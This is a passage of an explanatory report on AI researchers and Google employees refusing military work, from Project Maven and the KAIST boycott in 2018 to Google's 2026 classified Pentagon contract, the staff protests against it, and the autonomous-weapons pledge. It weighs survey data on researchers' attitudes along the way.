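# AI researchers who refuse military work: Project Maven, the KAIST boycott and the autonomous-weapons pledge

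## What military work AI researchers refuse, and how many refuse it

Some AI researchers and engineers refuse to work for armed forces or to do particular kinds of weapons work. Some did so publicly in 2018. In April, a letter against Project Maven signed by thousands of Google employees became public. The Pentagon (the US defence department) had begun Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with machine learning. The same month, more than fifty academics announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened an AI laboratory with an arms company. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which thousands of people signed.

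### Autonomous weapons and human control

Military AI systems differ in how much they do without a human decision. Some software labels drone video. It draws a box around a truck, for example, then an analyst looks at the box, and people make any decision to strike. Project Maven began as software of this sort. Other software recommends targets. It sifts intelligence, ranks people or buildings as candidates for attack, and gives the list to an officer, who approves or rejects each entry. A person launches a lethal autonomous weapon and sets the area or type of target, and the weapon then uses its sensors and software to select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack.

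The usual test for which military work to refuse is meaningful human control, which requires that a person have real power over a weapon's use of force. It has no agreed legal definition. Video-labelling software passes easily, and a weapon that hunts people over a wide area for days fails on almost any reading. Software that recommends targets is harder to judge. An officer who has an hour, the original footage and the authority to refuse controls the attack, but one who has half a minute per name and sees only a score approves it in form only. Both may be using the same software, so the engineer who builds it cannot ensure human control through good design alone. In a poll of 2,200 US adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 75% wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. Fewer would probably agree if they had to specify how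 much judgment is enough.

### Blanket and limited refusal

A blanket refusal covers all work for armed forces, while a limited refusal covers only particular military uses, such as autonomous weapons. The 2018 pledge was a limited refusal, since a signatory could still write logistics software for an army. The KAIST boycott had a limited aim, to keep the university away from autonomous weapons, though its signatories threatened to cut off all joint work with KAIST to achieve it. The Google letter came closest to a blanket refusal, since its signatories wanted the company out of the business of war and objected to a system that only labelled video.

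The boycott and the pledge had a forerunner in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute released in July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories, including thousands of AI and robotics researchers, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The ban would not cover remotely piloted drones if people made the targeting decisions. The signatories asked governments to act but promised nothing about their own work, so the letter was not quite a refusal. They also claimed, without citing a survey, that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons.

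Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a prominent recent example of limited refusal. It would not let the Pentagon use its model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon barred the model in response, as ARI reported in March 2026.

A month later, two researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, came close to recommending blanket refusal. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) urge colleagues to avoid military funding and collaboration wherever they can. Those who cannot should, they say, examine how their own research serves military agendas and look for collective ways to sabotage those agendas. They challenge limited refusal by applying the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of an implicated subject, someone who contributes to a harm or benefits from it without directing it, to researchers who have never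 worked on weapons. Much of their argument is based on an analysis by Widder and colleagues of Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023. Some of these solicitations were for "basic research" with no stated end use, yet their criteria included lasting ties between universities and the Pentagon, or training students for defence jobs. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia conclude that the "basic research" label gives scientists moral cover while drawing them into military work.

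If they are right, a researcher who turns down autonomous weapons work but takes a Pentagon grant for learning theory is making a distinction that the Pentagon does not make. The grant criteria are good evidence of what the Pentagon hopes to get for its money, but weaker evidence that any particular result ended up in a weapon. Someone who cares mainly about whether results end up in weapons can still reasonably prefer the limited position.

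### What researchers told the surveys

The most direct figures on how many researchers hold either position date from 2019 to 2021, shortly after the protests of 2018. The profession has grown and changed a great deal since then.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of company staff, conducted for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Its title quotes respondents on the best reason to take Pentagon AI work and the best reason not to. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, published the third survey, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*.

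| Survey | When | Who answered | Replies | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Autumn 2019 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | Support for researchers' work on military uses |
| Aiken and colleagues | March–May 2020 | AI-skilled staff of AI companies in six US metropolitan areas | 160 of about 4,000 (4%) | Own willingness to work on Pentagon-funded projects |
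| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | Software engineers at Silicon Valley firms and defence contractors, and computer science graduates | 1,178 (1.1%) | Comfort with described military uses |

Zhang and colleagues measured support on a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support). Work on lethal autonomous weapons averaged −1.3, military surveillance −0.3, and military logistics 0.5. About 58% strongly opposed the weapons work, while only 6% strongly opposed the logistics work. Each of the 524 respondents was asked about two of the three applications, so the 58% is a share of those asked about weapons (about 350 people, if the applications were assigned evenly). On these numbers, the 2015 signatories were roughly right about their colleagues' views on weapons, but would have been wrong to say the same of military work in general.

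Aiken and colleagues found much milder views in their CSET survey. Asked about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, 38% were positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding). Only 140 people answered that question, so the negative group is about three dozen people at most.

Their survey also included an experiment. Each respondent read about one hypothetical Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for, and said whether they would work on it. Of the 21 people who read about a contract to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing. Of the 19 who read about one to help US soldiers in combat, 42% (eight people) were. The combat contract was for augmented-reality headsets, and no version of the experiment tested a weapon that picks its own targets. Even so, fewer than half were willing to work on the headsets, though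 with groups this small a few different answers would change the result a lot.

The same respondents' answers give a rough idea of how refusers divide between those who reject all military work and those who reject only some. Aiken and colleagues listed factors that might make people more willing to take Pentagon work. Among the 33 people with a negative view who answered, the most popular factor was a global benefit such as humanitarian relief, and 45% picked administrative or non-combat applications. Many of them therefore disliked some Pentagon work more than the rest, though some may still have refused all of it. A majority of all respondents also said that funding limited to basic research would make them more willing, but Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia distrust that kind of funding.

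The scenarios in RAND's survey varied in distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and human oversight of the software, according to iHLS's *AI for Military Uses*. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of uses, and RAND concluded that no unbridgeable divide separated Silicon Valley from the Pentagon. Respondents were less comfortable with lethal force. At least 33% of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use*. Across the whole survey, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force without supervision, according to CSET's later comparison of its own survey with RAND's.

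### Why the pictures differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because respondents were asked about different uses. Zhang and colleagues asked about lethal autonomous weapons and RAND asked about unsupervised lethal force, and most respondents in both surveys objected. Aiken and colleagues asked in general terms about projects with Pentagon funding, which could include payroll software. A researcher who refuses only some military work could consistently answer "positive" to Aiken and "strongly oppose" to Zhang. CSET also points out that RAND asked about comfort, while CSET's own researchers asked about willingness to do the work. An engineer may be comfortable with an army using targeting software but not want to write it.

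The surveys also reached different groups. Zhang's respondents were authors at international conferences. Aiken and colleagues surveyed staff of US companies, and 63% of those who replied worked at a firm that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. People with experience of Pentagon-funded work were more positive about it. The experience may have improved their opinion, or those who objected may already have gone to work elsewhere. A single survey is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

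Low response rates weaken all of these findings, especially those from RAND's survey, where about 99 of every 100 people did not reply. The Pentagon's AI centre paid for the RAND study, according to Nextgov's *What Do You Think About Artificial Intelligence?* (2020), and engineers who wanted nothing to do with the military might well have ignored it. Aiken and colleagues offer a little evidence against that worry, since they saw no discernible change in the response rate when they removed references to defence and national security from some of their invitations. They still call their findings a first step and warn that people who did not respond may think differently. Their 24% and RAND's third are both poor estimates of the share of refusers in the profession. The ranking of which work people object to most is more reliable, because in all three surveys objections grew as the work came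 closer to killing.

More recent evidence is larger in scale but less direct, because it comes from a survey that did not ask whether respondents would turn down military work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from AI researchers in 92 countries, collected in June and July 2024. Respondents were much less keen on government money for military AI than for health or education. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do in the world. Researchers would almost have to believe this to refuse work on moral grounds, but O'Donovan and colleagues also saw signs of an opposing belief, a "division of moral labour" in which scientists answer for research and society answers for its uses. When respondents named their biggest worry, only 0.2% of answers concerned international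 competition or conflict. Some worries about armies probably fall under malicious use, the largest category at about 11%, where the sample answer names armed forces among the bad actors.

### What people say they would do

When Zhang and colleagues asked respondents what action they would take, 31% chose resigning or threatening to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Each respondent had seen only two of the three applications, which is a reason not to convert these percentages into head counts out of 524. In the CSET survey, resignation, public protest and speaking out publicly were the least popular responses to an employer's bid for a Pentagon contract. The most common response to the battlefield contract was to avoid working on it.

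A stated intention to resign is weak evidence of what someone will do. Ticking a survey box has no consequences, and this one also covered people who would only threaten to resign. Actually resigning puts a salary at risk, and sometimes a visa. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who want more resistance, accept that junior researchers and international students run greater risks than tenured professors. Researchers also need to know what their work is for before they can decide whether to refuse it, and only 17% of the CSET respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects.

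Events at Google in 2018 provide a rough check on the 31% figure. Aiken and colleagues recount that thousands of employees signed the letter and several resigned. The resignations fell far short of 31%, but the comparison is not quite fair to the survey respondents. Project Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract, so some who had meant to leave no longer had a reason to. Counting resignations also misses those who had stayed away in the first place. When Aiken and colleagues asked whether concerns about the Pentagon had ever affected a decision, respondents most often cited past choices about where to work or which projects to take on.

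## How Google employees opposed Pentagon contracts in 2018 and 2026

Employees who refuse military work cannot cancel a contract, but they can give their employer reasons to drop it. Good machine-learning engineers are hard to replace, so a company gets less done when some of them leave. Recruitment also becomes harder if those who stay stop recommending the company, and a public protest can damage its reputation with customers. This pressure works only if managers expect the losses to outweigh the contract and any later business it might bring. Google's managers gave way over Project Maven in 2018 but not over a classified AI contract in 2026.

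### Google's work on Maven

Google won its Maven contract in September 2017, through a Virginia contractor called ECS Federal, and did not announce it. Many employees first heard of it through an internal mailing list in late February 2018. Conger and Cameron made the contract public in March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A Google spokesperson told them the company was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified footage. The spokesperson said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

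Google's engineers worked directly with the military as well as providing free code. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), which drew on emails and an internal timeline of the project, reported that a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base in California in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the software. Engineers kept improving the product and its user interface with the military, and were considering harder uses than detecting, classifying and tracking objects.

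Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, a member of the defence sales team put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. The same person tied Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, a plan that led to a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Managers who gave up Maven therefore risked losing much more than $9 million.

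### The letter of 2018

The employees' letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, became public on 4 April 2018 with about 3,100 signatures. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduced the text. The employees demanded that Google cancel its Maven work immediately, and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

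Greene had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of uses, because the military could easily use the software for those tasks once it was delivered. They also rejected Microsoft's and Amazon's participation as a justification. They wrote that Google could not hand its moral responsibility to third parties, and that its reach into the lives of billions of users set it apart. They also warned that Maven would irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

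The letter threatened Google's brand, which some of its executives had worried about months earlier. In the leaked emails, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist of Google Cloud, feared that journalists would pick up the theme of Google secretly building AI weapons. She urged colleagues to protect the company's positive image.

Greene defended the work but made concessions. According to Fortune (2018), she said at a staff meeting in April that Google was drafting ethical principles and would not take on more work like Maven until they were in place. She also said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without them. She and others then hosted debates with speakers on both sides.

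Signatures rose to nearly 4,000 by May, when Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. Some thought people, not algorithms, should be responsible for potentially lethal work, and some thought Google should do no military work at all. They also complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. One realised they could not in good faith recommend that anyone join Google. More than 700 academics also signed their own letter against the contract.

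### What the employees obtained

On 1 June Greene told her staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 with "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). By then the letter had more than 4,000 signatures. The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it kept working on Maven for another nine months. The Intercept (2018) pointed out that day that Google had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts.

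Google published its AI Principles the following week, promising not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technologies whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google said it would continue to work with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

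The signatories had asked for a nearly blanket refusal, and Google gave them a limited one. The AI Principles may not have ruled out even Maven. Software that draws boxes around trucks is not a weapon, and whether it directly facilitates injury depends on how officers use the labelled footage. Google alone judged whether it was complying with the Principles, and it could change them at any time.

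### How Google returned to military work

In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In 2024, nearly 200 staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts. They made up about 5% of the laboratory, according to a TIME report quoted in Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*.

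In February 2025 Google removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. In the new text, the company promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025). They argued that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

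That July Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers in which the planned uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". By March 2026 Google had made Gemini agents available to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified work, and talks about classified networks were under way.

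### The protests of 2026

Staff began to organise in February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February. The total later reached about 900, roughly 800 of them from Google. More than 100 Google AI employees made similar demands in a letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder.

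Dean was among more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who filed a court brief in March supporting Anthropic, which had sued after the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading AI company would harm American competitiveness, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The Google employees risked little at work by signing, because Google was not a party to the case.

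In a new letter to Pichai in April, employees went further than the February letter and asked Google to refuse all classified work. The Pentagon runs its classified networks cut off from the public internet, so Google cannot see what officers ask its models or what they do with the answers. The signatories argued that Google therefore could not verify promises about particular uses, and could rule out harmful ones only by keeping its AI off those networks. In 2018 employees could point to a single project with a known purpose, whereas Gemini is a general-purpose model, and the same version could be used to summarise a meeting or help choose a target.

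More than 580 people signed the letter, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, and Quartz (2026) soon put the count above 600. Organisers sent it on Monday 27 April. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with the deal quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

### The terms of the classified contract

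Most of what is known about the terms comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, which other outlets relayed. According to The Jerusalem Post, the terms let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under a clause quoted by CGTN (2026), the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used for" them "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

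Lawyers generally write "shall not" to forbid something, while "should not" is closer to a statement of expectations. Legal experts told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that the clause places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It also leaves open how much oversight is "appropriate", and it can be read to allow domestic mass surveillance as long as someone supervises it. The remaining limit is the law, which currently lets agencies buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI. A model trained to refuse some requests might still have limited what the Pentagon could do, but Google has agreed to loosen those restrictions on request.

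Google's terms appear weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI has said it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee, missing from Google's, against some kinds of domestic surveillance. But Bullock had seen only part of OpenAI's contract and warned that other clauses might undo the guarantee.

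In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson called the deal "a responsible approach to supporting national security." The spokesperson said Google supports agencies in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance, and remains committed to the view that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the contract conceded to Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone, but was more worried about the precedent for later, more capable systems.

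### Resignations and the union drive

René Mayrhofer, a Google director, resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that Mayrhofer had come to see the decision as "unavoidable". Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, also resigned, as did a colleague, Alex Turner, who had spent two months trying to stop the deal from inside.

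Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, followed in October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on routing power more efficiently through electricity grids. She had signed the April letter, and complained at the time that management mainly told staff to trust it to sign good contracts. The day after Google announced the deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Her reasons for leaving also included Google's contract with Israel. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

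Other DeepMind staff in Britain are trying to gain bargaining power by unionising. On 12 November 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body for union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 staff in product-focused roles would be covered, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The unions filed after talks with management about voluntary recognition. A union official said management had treated staff concerns in those talks as a box-ticking exercise. Google replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith.

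The law would require Google to respect the result of a ballot. But compulsory recognition in Britain gives a union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, not over an employer's choice of customers. A recognised union could still make protest safer and better organised.

### Why the second protest obtained less

A much smaller share of the workforce signed in 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and about 190,000 in late 2025.

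| Letter | Signatures from Google staff | Share of Alphabet staff |
|---|---|---|
| Against Maven, April 2018 | 3,100 | 3.6% |
| Against Maven, June 2018 | 4,000 | 4.7% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", March 2026 | 800 | 0.4% |
| Against classified work, late April 2026 | 600 | 0.3% |
| Against classified work, early May 2026 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

To match the 2018 share, the April letter would have needed almost 9,000 signatures. The percentages depend on who is counted. Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018) put the first 3,100 signatures at "not quite 5%" of staff, which implies a smaller workforce and would raise the June figure to about 6%. But no plausible headcount would close a gap of about nine to one. A percentage of all staff may still understate dissent among the people who build the models, since the April signatories included senior DeepMind researchers.

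Some people probably didn't sign because they feared for their jobs. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers. About a third of the April signatories asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. But layoffs are a weaker explanation for why Google would ignore its leading AI researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere.

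The same former employee said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. This fits the evidence, because news of Maven had spread on such a list. In May 2026 some staff still did not know about the contract or the letter. But about 800 Google employees signed the February letter within weeks, so organising was still possible. The April signatories also had little time. Google signed the 2026 contract on the day their letter arrived, whereas staff in 2018 had months to protest against a contract already in progress.

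OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "any lawful use" terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for its classified networks. Google could therefore argue that its refusal would change little. It could have argued the same in 2018, when Amazon had competed for Maven and other contractors were ready to take over the work, but it left the project anyway, so willing rivals cannot be the main difference between 2018 and 2026.

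The threat of government retaliation was new. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government cancelled its contracts and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google's managers had good reason to fear the same. But Google had dropped its weapons exclusion a year before that dispute, and had been winning Pentagon business since 2022. Fear of retaliation may explain why Google did not refuse outright in April 2026, but not why it accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, which had kept control of its safety mechanisms without being blacklisted.

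The main reason is probably that Google's managers had come to want the business more than they feared the protest. In 2018 Google had one small contract that embarrassed it, and it stayed wary of defence projects for some time. By 2026 it had invested in Pentagon work for years, and it told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

OpenAI's experience the same spring suggests that pressure could still work. Its Pentagon deal led to staff dissent, the resignation of its head of hardware and robotics, and customer boycotts of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google's contract attracted less public attention, and its employees had to apply pressure largely alone.

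## The KAIST boycott and the pledge against autonomous weapons

The professors who boycotted KAIST in 2018 put pressure on the university by refusing scientific contact with it, since as outsiders they could not threaten to resign. The Future of Life Institute's pledge, by contrast, binds only the people who sign it.

### The centre at KAIST

KAIST and the arms company Hanwha Systems held the opening ceremony for their joint defence AI centre on 20 February 2018. They had signed the agreement in October 2017, according to KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*. *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part in four projects: an AI-based command system, navigation software for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system, and object-tracking software. Hanwha hoped to finish all four by the end of the year.

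None of these is a lethal autonomous weapon. The tracking software comes closest, since a weapon that attacks without a human decision has to follow its target, but an ordinary surveillance camera might need the same software. Much of the alarm came from the wording of Jun's article, which described the partners as joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms and explained that AI arms would "search for and eliminate targets without human control". The boycott's organisers later quoted that explanation of AI weapons in general as a description of what KAIST was developing. They had better grounds for worrying about the "global competition", a claim that Park traced to a press release announcing the centre in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*.

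Hanwha's other products added to the suspicion. The Hanwha group made cluster munitions, which a UN convention prohibits, though South Korea has not joined it. Norway had excluded Hanwha from its state pension fund on ethical grounds. The organisers also objected to a sentry robot, the SGR-A1, which they called fully autonomous. A Hanwha Systems spokesman replied that the firm's parent company made the cluster munitions. Park noticed that KAIST had begun to call its partner an "IT firm", although the partner's website advertised guided weapons.

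### What the boycotters withheld

Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, had been asking KAIST about the centre since early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018). In April, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) announced a boycott in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*. They would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The signatories worked in 30 countries, not including South Korea, and among them were Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field.

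A research university's international standing depends on visits, joint papers and invitations, which foreign professors can withdraw without anyone's permission. The signatories also risked much less than the Google employees who protested that spring, because KAIST did not employ them.

The boycott would have hurt many people who had nothing to do with the centre. The signatories threatened to cut off all 60 KAIST professors working on AI. Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory. Crowder (2018) conceded that Arkin might have a point, but expected little from that month's UN talks on autonomous weapons and thought that perhaps only extreme actions could slow their development. Boycotting only the centre's 25 researchers would have been fairer to their colleagues, but it would also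 have given KAIST's president less reason to respond.

### What KAIST promised

Taipei Times (2018) reported that KAIST replied within hours of the announcement. Shin said he was "saddened" by the threat and that the centre was working on logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. He did not mention object tracking, which KAIST listed in its description of the centre, according to Verdict.

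Walsh at first complained that the reply left "some questions unanswered". He had been advised that all four projects were autonomous weapons projects. According to Park, KAIST said it would continue its work with Hanwha and its defence research. The 56 signatories called off the boycott anyway on 9 April, five days after the announcement.

Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, reproduced Shin's assurances, which can be compared with the demand:

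| | Demand in the letter | Shin's promise for KAIST | Shin's statement about the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | The centre | The whole university | The centre |
| Commitment | "will not develop" | "will not conduct any research activities" | "does not intend to develop" |
| Rules out | "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" | "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" | "any lethal autonomous weapon systems" |

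On paper, the signatories got slightly more than they had asked for. Shin repeated their key phrase exactly and extended the promise to the whole university, and to research as well as development. His statement about the centre was weaker because it was about intentions, which can change, but the wider promise also covered the centre as part of KAIST.

Neither side said what meaningful human control required, so Shin could accept the demand without changing any of the four projects. Nobody was responsible for checking that KAIST kept its word, and the signatories did not ask it to publish details of the research. They could have resumed the boycott if KAIST broke its promise, but military research is often secret, so they might not have found out.

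Some later accounts credit the boycott with more than this. The title of Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* is hard to reconcile with KAIST's statement that its research would continue. *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, treats the KAIST case as evidence that scientists can help prevent autonomous weapons. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) is more careful and reports only that KAIST "clarified" that it would not work on such weapons. If KAIST never planned to build one, the boycott did not stop one, but it did obtain a public promise that critics can cite if KAIST ever starts.

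### What became of the centre

In a further gesture to its critics, KAIST set up an ethics subcommittee on AI and invited Walsh to speak about autonomous weapons at a workshop in June (Jun, 2018, *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*).

KAIST's chronology, which runs to 2021, lists the founding of the Hanwha centre but not its closure, and it is unclear whether the researchers finished the four projects. KAIST's military work grew despite the boycott. In May 2018, six weeks after the boycott ended, KAIST signed an agreement with the South Korean navy. In 2019 it opened an AI cooperation centre with the army in March and won a seven-year project to host a Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which was meant to secure core technologies and attract skilled people to defence work.

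In May 2023 the army opened a research centre on the campus. It was the first time a South Korean military organisation had set up inside a civilian educational or research institution, according to KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (2023). Hanwha also returned to KAIST, where its aerospace company opened a centre to develop self-driving military vehicles for rough ground, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. Hanwha Systems, the original partner, signed a defence AI agreement with KAIST and more than ten other organisations in July 2025.

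None of these projects clearly breaks Shin's promise. A self-driving vehicle does not choose people to kill, though an army could later arm it. The boycotters also had not asked KAIST to give up defence research. Walsh thought that clearing a minefield was "a perfect job for a robot", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). Their refusal was limited, so KAIST could satisfy it while expanding nearly all its other work for the armed forces.

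### The pledge of July 2018

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, announced the pledge on 18 July 2018 at IJCAI, a large AI conference in Stockholm. By then 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations had signed (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). The signatories called on governments to adopt laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Until such laws existed, they promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of the weapons.

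Conn explained in the announcement that the pledge did not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could therefore work on missile defence, or on a drone whose pilot decides when to fire.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* had about 260 entries for organisations by November 2025, including a few duplicates. Some signatories, such as architects, a religious order and a medical association, were unlikely ever to build a weapon. The pledge matters more for those who could contribute to one. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, but Google is not listed. DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals, as did Elon Musk and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research.

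The pledge page has a form for adding a name but no procedure for withdrawing one. The text does not provide for anyone to monitor or penalise signatories, and it does not define "support". Only conscience and the risk of public embarrassment hold signatories to it. These gaps hardly mattered for most signatories for years, because nobody asked them to build an autonomous weapon.

Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 barred any military or intelligence use of its technology. That was close to a blanket refusal, whereas the 2018 pledge covered only autonomous weapons and left DeepMind free to do a great deal of other military work.

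### Whether staying at Google counts as support

The pledge's hardest test was Google's classified contract of April 2026, whose clause on autonomous weapons was not binding. A laboratory that signed the pledge does much of the work on Gemini, which Dean helped lead.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, believes the contract and Google's earlier removal of its weapons exclusion appear to violate the pledge. In his view, people who promise not to support autonomous weapons cannot keep building AI for a company that sells it without restrictions to a military that wants such weapons.

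The signatories who stayed have a reasonable defence. The contract does not commission a weapon, and Gemini is too large and slow to run on a drone. Armies also use ordinary operating systems and processors, and few people would say that everyone who works on those supports autonomous weapons. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon.

But the pledge also covers development. A model that cannot fly a drone might still write the targeting software for one, or help engineers train a smaller model that runs on board. Google also knew more about its customer than a processor maker usually does. It negotiated directly with the Pentagon, which had just punished Anthropic for refusing to allow fully autonomous weapons. Because Google cannot see what officers do on classified networks, its employees may never learn whether their work ended up in such a weapon.

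The contract alone therefore doesn't show that anyone broke the pledge, but it makes it very hard for signatories to know whether they are keeping it. How much that matters depends on the signatory's job. An engineer on Google Maps has little to do with weapons, whereas Dean helped lead the work on the model that Google was selling. A promise not to support something usually includes taking some care to avoid it, and senior signatories had more power to do so. This also applies to Musk, whose company xAI accepted "any lawful use" terms before Google did.

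### Turner's campaign

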